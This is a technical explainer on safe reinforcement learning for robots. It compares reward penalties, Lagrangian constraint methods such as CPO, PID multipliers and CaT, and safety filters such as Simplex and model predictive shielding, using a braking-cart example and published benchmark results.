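In the first four cases, the right policy does not have the highest return. In the last case, every step earns 1 point wherever the robot is, so training could just as well produce a robot that never leaves site 1. The correct weights exist and give the correct maximum return, but they do not determine which policy to choose. Adjusting the weights automatically during training does not solve the problem by itself, because every setting it can reach falls under one of the five cases. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve it by giving the policy the changing weights as an extra input and continuing to update them while the robot runs.

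The trouble arises because the right policy has to mix actions. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that chooses one fixed action in each state, and a policy that mixes actions can be optimal only if those actions tie. Problems with budgets often require a mixture. For example, if the designer allows one crash in 1,000 runs and the risky route from earlier causes one in 100, the best policy takes that route in a tenth of the runs. With a penalty below 1,000 points, training favours taking the route every time, which causes ten times the allowed number of crashes. Above 1,000, it favours never taking the route, which leaves the crash budget unused. At exactly 1,000, the policy earns the same however often it takes the route.

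This does not contradict the finite-penalty theorem, which concerns a risk budget of zero. A device that must never fail has to stay in the safe set, which is equivalent to removing every action that leaves it. The remaining problem is an ordinary one with a single reward, so it has an optimal policy without any mixing. Massiani and colleagues also make this distinction, and give their own two-state example of a non-zero risk budget that no penalty can reliably enforce.

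Whether a penalty in the reward can enforce safety depends on the requirement. "Never hit the wall" allows no violations, so in principle a penalty can express it. A limit on average motor torque, or a minimum share of time at each site, constrains an average, and a penalty with a fixed weight may fail to enforce it even with perfect optimisation. A fixed weight does work if only one policy is optimal at the correct weight.

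### Penalties in experiments

Theory does not establish how well penalties work with the networks, rewards and training times that engineers use. Dalal and colleagues tested penalties on four simulated tasks in 2018. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target while staying inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching or crossing a boundary ended the episode.

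The penalty applied within a set margin of each boundary. It was 1 point for the ball, which could earn up to 1 point per step, and 1,000 for the spaceship, which earned 1,000 for reaching the target. The researchers tried six margins, from 0.08 to 0.23 (the corridor was 1 unit wide), with ten random seeds each. No margin eliminated violations. The best margin differed from task to task with no clear pattern, and on the spaceship tasks the penalty lowered returns. Adding a safety layer, which corrected each action before the simulator carried it out, eliminated violations in all four tasks with all ten seeds. It also sped up learning, because episodes no longer ended at the walls.

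The comparison favours the safety layer less clearly when only finished policies are considered. Dalal and colleagues varied the margin but not the size of the penalty, so a larger penalty might have worked better. They also counted violations throughout training, including the early stages when the penalised policy had learned little. The safety layer also had the advantage of a model already fitted to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, some of which could themselves end in a violation.

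*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) removes one of these doubts by testing policies only after training had converged. Kiemel and Kröger trained networks to move all seven joints of a simulated KUKA industrial arm as fast as possible for five seconds, within limits on each joint's position and speed. With "hard" penalties, the reward dropped to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit. With "soft" penalties, it fell gradually once a joint passed half of its maximum position or speed. In the third version, the network could choose only accelerations that left the arm able to stay within its limits later. The table gives results over 1,000 runs per network, with speed as a fraction of the limit.

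| Method | Decisions per second | Average speed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | 240 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Soft penalties | 240 | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Hard penalties | 240 | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| Enforced limits | 20 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalties | 20 | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalties | 20 | 0.58 | 41.5% |

Enforcing the limits was both safer and faster than using penalties. Moving fast requires working close to the limits, which the soft penalties discouraged. The hard penalties left more freedom, but some joints exceeded their speed limit by up to 69%.

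These hard penalties were mild, however. For each violation, the arm lost only that step's reward, so a short violation could increase the total reward if it led to faster motion later. By the arithmetic above, a much larger penalty might have prevented most violations. The study is therefore consistent with the finite-penalty theorem, but it shows that two penalties an engineer might reasonably choose can fail in different ways.

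Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25%. They subtracted a torque penalty from the reward at every step, and compared several fixed penalty weights with one that their algorithm adjusted during training. Each cell below gives the average torque, followed by the reward.

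| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
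| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the four-legged ant met the torque limit and kept most of its reward. The same weight stopped the half-cheetah from making any progress and left the swimmer and the humanoid above the limit. Even a weight of 100 did not bring the humanoid's torque down, although using no torque would have met the limit. Training had therefore failed to find a good policy for the reward it was given, and the finite-penalty theorem assumes that this kind of failure does not happen.

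Tessler and colleagues point out that a robot able to earn a high return needs a larger weight on its costs, and that returns rise during training. A weight that is right at the end of training may therefore be far too large at the start, when the robot can reduce its costs most easily by barely moving. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, describe the same dilemma for collisions, where low penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration.

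The adjusted weight was more consistent, but not always better. It left three robots slightly above 25%. The walker met the limit with no penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with the adjusted weight. The fixed weights included nothing between 0.1 and 100, so a finer search would probably have found better values for some robots. Such a search requires training a new policy for each value, and the results suggest it should be repeated for each robot.

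### What a correctly sized penalty cannot do

A penalty discourages the actions that led to a failure, but only after the learner has experienced that failure. As Dalal and colleagues note, a learner that starts with a random policy has to violate a limit often enough for the penalty's effect to spread back to earlier decisions. Even with the correct penalty, the cart has to hit the wall many times before it learns to brake in time. In a simulator these collisions only use computing time, but on a real track each one could damage the cart.

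A penalty cannot check the policy's actions after training. Kiemel and Kröger consider this a particular concern when engineers move the policy from a simulator to a real robot, where the same actions can have different effects.

Suppose training has taught the cart to brake at the last safe moment, 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s. On a wet track that halves its deceleration to 1 m/s², the cart brakes at the same point and hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. The penalty was large enough to teach safe braking on the simulated track, and making it larger would not have moved the braking point. A filter set for the dry track would also brake too late until an engineer corrected its braking value.

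## How is a constraint built into training?

A designer who uses a penalty has to guess its weight, and the right weight depends on the other rewards and on how rare failures are. In constrained training, the designer instead sets a limit, such as a maximum number of collisions per run or a maximum share of time above a given torque. The algorithm then enforces the limit by adjusting the penalty weight, restricting policy updates or cutting off reward. The quantity being limited is the first thing that determines what the finished policy may do.

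### What a constraint can say

Suppose two carts each approach the wall thousands of times. One bumps it on every run, doing €1 of damage each time. The other crashes once in every 100 runs, doing €100 of damage, and otherwise stops cleanly. Both average €1 of damage per run, so they count the same under a limit on average damage but differently under most other limits.

| Limit | Cart that always bumps the wall | Cart that crashes once in 100 runs |
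|---|---|---|
| Average damage of at most €1 per run | Meets it | Meets it |
| Damage in at most 2% of runs | Breaks it | Meets it |
| Average damage of at most €10 in the worst 1% of runs | Meets it | Breaks it |
| No damage at any step of any run | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Most algorithms for deep networks use an expected-cost constraint, the kind of limit in the first row. If each failure adds 1 point of cost and the limit is 0.01 points per episode, a policy that fails once in 100 episodes meets the constraint, even though it fails about 100 times over 10,000 episodes.

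A limit on the probability of failure is harder to train for. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers usually replace it with an approximation, such as a budget on the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps keeps the probability of failure at or below 1%. But the budget can be much too strict. A policy that fails in 0.5% of runs, and takes 50 unsafe steps in each of them, meets the 1% limit but has an expected 0.25 unsafe steps, 25 times the budget. If every failure ends the episode, the expected number of unsafe steps equals the probability of failure.

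Some methods limit the share of time steps with a violation, but even a small limit can allow frequent violations. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 500 steps in a ten-second run, so a limit of 0.1% of steps allows an average of one violation every two runs.

The third row of the table limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst share of episodes. *TRC* (2023) builds this measure into training. Results on a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022) show why the worst episodes matter. With Constrained Policy Optimization, the average cost was 16.75, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 53 and one in a hundred at least 73. A method that limited the cost of the worst episodes reduced the average to 1.02. More than nine episodes in ten then had no cost, but the worst one in a hundred still had a cost of at least 39.

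A hard constraint must hold with probability 1. It can apply to each step, as a torque limit does, or to a running total. For example, a robot may draw power at any rate as long as no run uses more energy than the battery holds.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c to the reward at each step. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

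where J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] is the expected discounted cost and d is the budget. With several limits, each has its own cost and budget.

The discount factor can weaken the limit by shrinking the cost of later violations. With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps into a run counts as only 0.0066 of a collision, so a policy that collides at that point in every run still meets a discounted budget of 0.01. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that for machines that run continuously, a bound on discounted cost need not bound the long-run average. Tessler and colleagues avoid the problem by using the discounted cost only to guide the policy and comparing the original, undiscounted cost with the budget.

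The standard way to solve a CMDP combines return and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize L for that policy. If a policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low, so the algorithm will not select it. If a policy stays within its budget, no positive λ can lower L below J(π), so only the return counts.

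For any fixed λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of a violation. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the first measured cost is 60, it exceeds the budget by 35 and λ rises to 0.35, so each point of cost cancels 0.35 points of reward. A second measurement of 40 raises λ to 0.50. If the cost then falls to 20, which is 5 below the budget, λ drops to 0.45.

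Tessler and colleagues prove that this kind of scheme converges to a policy within the budget if λ changes much more slowly than the policy and training cannot get stuck at a policy that exceeds the budget. The second condition is plausible for a limit on motor torque, because a robot can always reduce its torque to zero. Even with the correct λ, several policies can tie for best, and some of them may exceed the budget, as in the monitoring task with two sites.

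Rare failures make the measurement noisy. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 1% of episodes, the budget is 0.01, and the algorithm runs 100 episodes between updates. Although the policy exactly meets the budget, the algorithm observes no failures about 37% of the time and lowers λ, and observes two or more about 26% of the time and raises λ. Running more episodes per update reduces the noise, and so does using a cost that occurs more often, such as one for every step the cart spends outside its safe set.

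With a budget of zero, λ can never fall, because the measured cost can never be below the budget. A run of early failures therefore leaves the penalty weight high for the rest of training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) still gives ten constrained methods a limit of 0 because its goal is policies that almost never fail.

The multiplier can also replace the hand-tuned weights of an entire reward. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero and described a task only through constraints. Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic, wheeled legs, had to stand up from a random pose. At the last time step, every hip angle had to be within 0.001 radians of its target and the body had to be level. Throughout, the body had to stay off the floor and no hip could turn faster than 2 radians per second. Training found a weight for each constraint, and the policy stood the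 robot up in simulation and then on the real machine. Policies trained with five hand-written rewards did not reach the target pose, though other rewards might work.

### Why costs oscillate

In the plain update, λ is a running total of past excesses, so it responds late. Suppose the cart's cost would settle at the budget of 25 if λ were 0.3. In the example above, λ is still 0.45 when the cost has already fallen to 20, so training keeps pushing the cost down. Even if the cost stayed at 20, λ would need three more updates to fall to 0.3. By then the policy is more conservative than necessary. λ keeps falling while the cost is below 25, so the policy takes more risks and the cost exceeds the budget again.

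Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. A running total of errors is the integral term of a PID controller, and a controller with only that term tends to oscillate. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. They added the two missing terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δe)

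where e = J_c − d is the current excess, Σe is the running total and Δe is the latest change. The proportional term acts as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and disappears as soon as it no longer does. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is still climbing. With K_P and K_I both at 0.01 and no derivative term, the same three measurements give the following multipliers.

| Measured cost | Plain update | With proportional term |
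|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With the proportional term, the multiplier is highest when the cost is highest. Stooke and colleagues show that the policy's weights and the plain multiplier together behave like a mass on a spring, and that the proportional term adds damping. On a simulated task with a cost limit of 200, the plain method oscillated throughout training, while the PID version settled and mostly kept to the limit.

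Other researchers have not always found that PID multipliers improve on plain ones. *Saute RL* reported no significant difference between the two, even after considerable tuning.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also takes into account the slope of the constraint, which is how fast the cost changes as the network's weights change. When the cost exceeds the budget, the method divides the excess by the slope to estimate how far the weights have to move to bring the cost back within budget. An excess of 10 requires a move of 2 units if the slope is 5, but only 0.2 units if the slope is 50. A correction that ignores the slope is too weak in the first case or overshoots in the second. The extra correction is zero whenever the policy is within its budget, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

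### Updates that stay within the limit

A multiplier reacts to violations after they have happened. Achiam and colleagues tried to prevent them at each update with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). This is difficult because the algorithm only has data from the current policy, and these data are of little use for evaluating a policy that acts very differently.

CPO therefore considers only new policies close to the current one. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that grows as the two policies' action probabilities move apart, and keeps the average divergence below a small value δ. The permitted policies form the trust region. Within it, CPO estimates the cost of a new policy π′ as

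J_c(π) + (average cost advantage of π′) / (1 − γ)

The cost advantage of an action is the extra future cost it causes compared with what the current policy usually does. A corresponding formula estimates the return. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such estimates work for policies near the current one because their values and slopes match the true ones at the current policy.

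Each update then picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those in the trust region whose estimated cost is within the budget. If the current cost is 20 and the budget is 25, the update may raise the estimated cost by at most 5. For a network with thousands of weights, CPO replaces the return and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. With these approximations, the search region is an ellipsoid with the part that exceeds the cost limit cut off.

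Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit. In that case, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a related method designed to satisfy limits at every step with high probability, takes a recovery step intended only to reduce the violation. Because the approximations can be wrong, it also checks each proposed update and shortens it until the constraint holds.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed the budget after an exact update:

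J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound shows that smaller steps are safer, but it is too loose to be of much practical use. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the excess is 140, while a device that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would accumulate only 100 after discounting. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never breaks the limit in theory, but it would change the policy too slowly to be practical, so CPO uses the trust region instead.

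### Making the constraint part of the state

Another approach gives the policy information about how well it is meeting the constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solved the monitoring task this way, using the changing multiplier λ as an input to the network. During training, the algorithm draws many values of λ at random and trains the policy to behave as well as possible for each. In use, the device updates λ from the costs it measures.

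For example, a robot's average motor torque may have to stay below 25%. A steep climb at 40% raises λ, and the robot slows down because its policy has learned to move gently when λ is high. As the average comes down, λ falls and the robot speeds up again. Because λ keeps changing as the robot runs, no single value has to be right.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average then meets the limit with probability 1, and that the return is close to the best possible, with a gap proportional to the step size η. The proof requires a policy that can satisfy the limits with some margin, and a network that has learned the best behaviour for every λ. The guarantee holds only while the system keeps updating λ, not if an engineer freezes λ at its latest value. It also doesn't ensure that torque stays within the limit in any particular hour, since a period of low torque can make up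 for a period of high torque.

*Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state instead. The budget starts at d and shrinks with every cost, and once it runs out, the policy receives a very large penalty in place of the reward. A cart can therefore behave more cautiously once it has used most of its budget. An ordinary policy cannot adjust in this way because its state does not include the costs so far. On the driving task with the long tail, the average cost fell to 0.22, and fewer than one episode in a hundred had any cost. All six methods had similar task scores, between 2.72 and 2.96.

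Yu and colleagues point to another advantage of this approach. Whenever a multiplier changes, so does the reward r − λc, and the algorithm's estimates of future return become out of date. If the state includes the accumulated violation z, the rule for the reward can stay fixed. They use

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the total after the step and Φ grows with the violation. This has the same form as the potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, and its terms cancel in the same way. But here the potential at the end of the run depends on the policy's behaviour. What remains is the total reward minus Φ of the final violation, which is exactly the charge that the designer wants.

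For problems with a finite number of states and actions, the method's total constraint violation provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A run 100 times longer accumulates about ten times the violation, so the average per step falls to about a tenth. The method stores a value for every state, so the proof does not extend to a neural network that controls a robot.

### Cutting off the reward after a violation

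Legged robots may have a dozen limits, and a Lagrangian method usually needs a multiplier and a separate estimate of future cost for each one. *CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", avoids this. When the robot exceeds a limit, the training algorithm treats the episode as though it had ended with a certain probability, so that the policy loses some of its future reward. For a soft constraint, the probability is

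δ = p × (size of the violation) / (largest violation seen so far)

with a maximum of p. If several limits are broken at once, only the largest δ counts. For a hard constraint, such as a fall, any violation cuts off all later reward.

Suppose p is 25% and a knee exceeds its torque limit by half of the largest excess so far. Then δ is 12.5%, and the policy keeps 87.5% of its reward. If the knee stays at that torque for ten steps, only 26% of the reward remains. The simulated robot can keep moving throughout, because the algorithm only multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and reduces its estimate of future reward accordingly. This adds a few lines of code to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm. *CaT* used this method to train Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, to cross difficult terrain.

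Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, pointed out a flaw in combining this method with penalties. The factor 1 − δ applies to the whole reward, so it shrinks penalties too. For example, a movement that earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for high power use has a total reward of −2. If it also breaks a soft limit with δ = 25%, the total rises to −1.5, and if it breaks a hard limit, the total rises to 0. The violation also cuts off later reward, but this discourages violations only if the later reward is positive.

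The flaw matters because designers usually penalise power use and jerky movement, which tend to rise with the torques and speeds that the constraints limit. The discount on the penalty therefore applies just when the robot is moving most violently.

Their remedy is to make every part of the reward zero or positive. Instead of subtracting points for power use ψ, the designer adds a bonus of e^(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as power use rises. With a power use of 3μ, the movement above earns about 1.05 points if it respects the limits, 0.79 if it breaks the soft limit and 0 if it breaks the hard one. Violations can then only lower the return. This follows from the algebra; the experiments varied the set of constraints and did not compare the two forms of reward.

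These experiments used a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity. It had ten seconds to walk towards a target up to 2.5 m away and place its gripper there. The table gives the share of time the robot exceeded each soft limit, averaged over 5,000 episodes on easy terrain. Both policies were trained with the hard limits.

| Soft limit | Trained with soft limits | Trained without them |
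|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |
| Joint far from its normal angle | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The constraints changed the robot's behaviour, but the policy still exceeded its speed limit for more than a second per episode on average. This follows from the task, because the robot covers 2.5 m in ten seconds at the limit of 0.25 m/s. It could therefore reach the farthest targets in time only by exceeding the limit or by moving at it from the start. A soft constraint lets the policy break the limit whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected loss. The figures do not show how far the robot exceeded each limit.

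The policy trained with soft limits broke no hard limit in 5,000 episodes. The robot never fell, hit the ground with anything but its feet, or landed too hard. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700.

### Benchmark results

Most comparisons of these methods use small simulated robots. OpenAI released the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019, and other researchers later extended it as Safety-Gymnasium. Its tasks include navigation, where a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and velocity tasks, where a robot has to run forward without exceeding a speed limit.

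Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in the first Safety Gym comparison, although CPO requires much more computation per update.

Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. The table shows four of the algorithms on the navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with the plain multiplier update. Each cell gives the final cost, followed by the return.

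| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 22.0, 21.8 | 25.1, 6.4 | 26.9, 22.6 | 23.7, 23.8 |
| Point robot, buttons | 24.1, 9.1 | 24.0, 1.4 | 25.0, 7.0 | 24.4, 10.2 |
| Car, goals | 26.8, 27.7 | 24.6, 6.2 | 27.4, 26.7 | 24.0, 27.1 |
| Car, buttons | 25.8, 0.5 | 32.7, −1.4 | 33.3, 0.9 | 23.4, 0.7 |

CSPO finished below the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian finished above it on four, twice by less than a point. The PID version also finished above it on four, and it earned far less reward on the navigation tasks. IPO, whose objective includes a barrier that should keep the policy strictly inside the limit, finished above it on eight.

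CSPO's advantage may be smaller for other users, because its designers ran the comparison and chose one setting of its main parameter for navigation and another for running. Another algorithm also did better than CSPO on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, earning 2,871 points with a cost of 20.3 while CSPO earned 2,008.

Other recent benchmarks rank the methods differently. In *CRAX* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian had the best safety record and was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tested algorithms on planning problems from operations research. The three most stable were CPO, a Lagrangian trust-region method and one related algorithm, but CPO was never the best performer. Lagrangian methods that reuse old experience were less consistent in *SafeOR-Gym* than those that learn only from the current policy's data. In *CRAX*, the two kinds performed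 equally well, but reusing old data made training about three times slower.

With rankings this unstable, PPO-Lagrangian is a sensible first choice because it is simple and usually comes close to the limit, but users still need to test whether it is good enough for their task. A final cost just below 25 is an average, so individual episodes can have much higher costs.

### What a trained constraint guarantees

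At best, constrained training guarantees that the average cost stays within its limit after convergence, in the environment used for training. Most deep learning methods aim for this but have not been proven to achieve it. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under an expected-cost constraint. They report that twelve of these, including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method, have no theoretical guarantee of safety. The other six have a guarantee after convergence, and only one of those guarantees also covers the training period. The proofs for CPO and for Tessler and colleagues' method rest on exact updates or on assumptions that engineers cannot check for a neural network.

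Training usually stops after a fixed number of steps, possibly while the cost is rising. An engineer can reduce this risk by saving several policies, testing each one in new episodes and choosing one that stays below the limit. The tests require many episodes when failures have to be rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one episode in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

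The average also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose the cart never fails when it starts slowly and fails in 5% of runs when it starts fast. If one in five training runs starts fast, the failure rate is 1%, and the policy meets a budget of 0.01. If half of the runs on the real track start fast, the rate is 2.5%, even though the cart, brakes and track match the simulator exactly.

Most of these methods, like a penalty, affect only the network's weights. State augmentation is an exception because the device keeps tracking the constrained quantity after training, and the policy responds to it. This works for motor wear or average torque, where a robot can make up for an excess later. If the constraint is on collisions, the tracked value changes only after the cart has hit the wall.

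## How does a safety filter change an unsafe action?

A safety filter checks each action before the actuators carry it out, so it can prevent even the first collision. To do so, it needs a way to predict where an action leads.

### Clipping and rate limits

The simplest filter is a clip, which replaces any command outside a fixed range, such as ±2 m/s² for the cart, with the nearest limit of that range. A rate limit restricts how much the command can change from one period to the next, which protects motors and gears from sudden jolts. Neither filter needs a model of the device.

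Neither the clip nor the rate limit keeps the cart off the wall. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is within the allowed range whether the wall is 50 m or 50 cm away, so the clip lets it through. A rate limit can make a collision more likely by delaying braking. Suppose the command may change by at most 0.5 m/s² per period of 0.1 s. If the cart is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the order to brake arrives, full braking starts only in the eighth period. A cart that was moving at 4.2 m/s when the order arrived has then covered another 3.1 m and is still moving at 4.2 m/s. An engineer who installs such a limit has to add those 3.1 m to the stopping distance.

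Because the cart has inertia, a clip that depends only on the distance is not enough. It would be enough if the policy set the cart's speed directly, because capping the speed at d/0.1 would stop the cart from covering the remaining distance d within one period. But the policy sets the acceleration, which affects the distance only by first changing the speed. Within a single period, braking fully instead of accelerating fully changes the cart's position by just 2 cm.

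### Monitor, fallback and intervention

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, describes a structure common to filters that handle inertia. A monitor checks the proposed action. A fallback controller can keep the device safe, starting from its current state, by abandoning the task if necessary. An intervention rule determines what the actuators receive when the monitor rejects an action. The rule may substitute the fallback controller's action or project the proposed action onto the nearest allowed one. With masking, the filter removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses.

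For example, the cart might be 5 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, with a policy that keeps outputting an acceleration of 2 m/s². The monitor computes the state the cart would be in one period later and compares the distance left at that point with the distance needed to stop.

| Period | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 m/s | 4.59 m | 4.41 m | Allow |
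| Second | 4.4 m/s | 4.16 m | 4.84 m | Reject |

To find the nearest allowed action in the second period, write u for the acceleration. After 0.1 s the cart's speed will be 4.2 + 0.1u and its distance from the wall 4.17 − 0.005u, so the action is allowed if

4.17 − 0.005u ≥ (4.2 + 0.1u)² / 4

Within the cart's range, this holds when u is −1.13 or lower. A projecting filter therefore brakes at about 1.1 m/s². This leaves no margin, so from the next period on, the filter allows only full braking until the cart stops at the wall.

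A filter that replaces the action brakes fully at once, which preserves the margin of 0.18 m. It keeps braking fully until the cart slows to about 0.8 m/s, when the margin allows one more period of acceleration. Now suppose the policy can choose only among accelerations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s². Masking leaves all five available in the first period and only −2 in the second.

The safety guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained network. Hsu and colleagues prove this for any filter that meets two requirements. The monitor must approve an action only if the fallback controller could still keep the device safe afterwards, and the filter must never pass on a rejected action when the monitor would approve the fallback controller's action. Suppose the fallback controller can keep the cart safe now. If the monitor approves the policy's action, the fallback controller can still keep the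 cart safe one period later. If the monitor rejects it, the filter can use the fallback controller's action, which also leaves the cart in a state where the fallback controller can keep it safe. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so the fallback controller can always keep the cart safe, though it may never have to act.

A perfect filter would intervene only when an action is about to take the device out of its safe set. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe a more ambitious ideal, a filter that minimises its total interference over all future time. No filter can do that, because it would have to know what the policy or a human operator will propose. Practical filters instead minimise the change to the current action, although a small correction now may force a large one later, as it does on the cart.

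The harder problem is to find a certified set (the states that the filter can certify as safe) large enough to be useful. A small one is easy to find. In a static environment, a robot standing still clear of any obstacle can stay safe by never moving, but a filter that certified only those states would be useless. The methods below differ mainly in how they find a larger set and how much computation they leave for when the policy proposes an action.

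### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, an older engineering form of the safety filter, pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted backup. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the trusted controller when the state nears the edge of the region from which that controller can recover. It switches back once the machine is well inside the region again. An engineer can therefore replace an older control program with a neural network without changing the safety argument.

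The engineer has to establish the region beforehand. Wabersich and colleagues describe a classic method for a trusted controller that holds the device near an operating point. The engineer looks for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls towards zero under the trusted controller. The region is then all states where this quantity is below some threshold. At the edge of the region, the trusted controller always moves the device inwards or along the edge, so the device can never leave, by a theorem Nagumo proved in 1942.

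This approach takes little computation but is often restrictive. Engineers usually design the trusted controller with a linear approximation of the device that is accurate only near the operating point, so they have to choose a low threshold, which makes the region small.

Switching also causes chatter. If the policy keeps pushing outwards, control can pass back and forth between the two controllers many times a second. Wabersich and colleagues suggest keeping the trusted controller in control for a short fixed time after each handover. This time has to be long enough to stop the chatter, but if it is too long, the policy is rarely in control.

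### Simulating the fallback controller

In model predictive shielding, the filter tests the fallback controller in a fast simulation during every period instead of working out the region in advance. It simulates the proposed action for one period, followed by the fallback controller for several seconds. It lets the action through if the simulated device avoids failure throughout and ends in a small set of known safe states, such as standing still. Otherwise it switches to the fallback controller, which it already checked from the present state in the previous period.

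On the cart, the fallback controller brakes fully. In the first period, the simulated cart accelerates for 0.1 s, brakes for 2.1 s and stops 18 cm from the wall, so the filter allows the action. In the second period, the simulated cart hits the wall at 1.6 m/s, so the filter rejects the action. These decisions match the stopping-distance formula because full braking is the best fallback here. If the fallback controller braked at only 1 m/s², the simulated cart would need 8 m to stop from 4 m/s. The filter then could not certify the starting state, 5 m from the wall, even though full braking would stop the cart in time.

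The method also works when the obstacles' locations are unknown. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that maps a static environment as it moves. The filter treats everything outside the mapped free space as a possible obstacle and rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within that space. If the cart's sensors detect 10 m of clear track, the filter limits its speed to about 6.3 m/s. The limit rises as the sensors detect more clear track.

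A safety filter can be needlessly strict if it tests a switch to the fallback controller after only one period. In one simulated test by Kim and colleagues, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s. The fallback controller drove the robot into a side pocket, where it could shelter. With model predictive shielding, the robot retreated whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal.

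A related filter called gatekeeper solved the task by also testing later switches to the fallback controller. It looks for the longest time, here up to ten seconds, that the main controller can run before the fallback has to take over. The robot sheltered from the obstacle once, then left the pocket and reached the goal. The main controller was in charge 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, given the same fallback controller and update times.

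When the main controller is a neural network, the longer search requires the filter to simulate the network's future decisions and the sensor readings it would receive, whereas model predictive shielding needs only the action that the network has just proposed.

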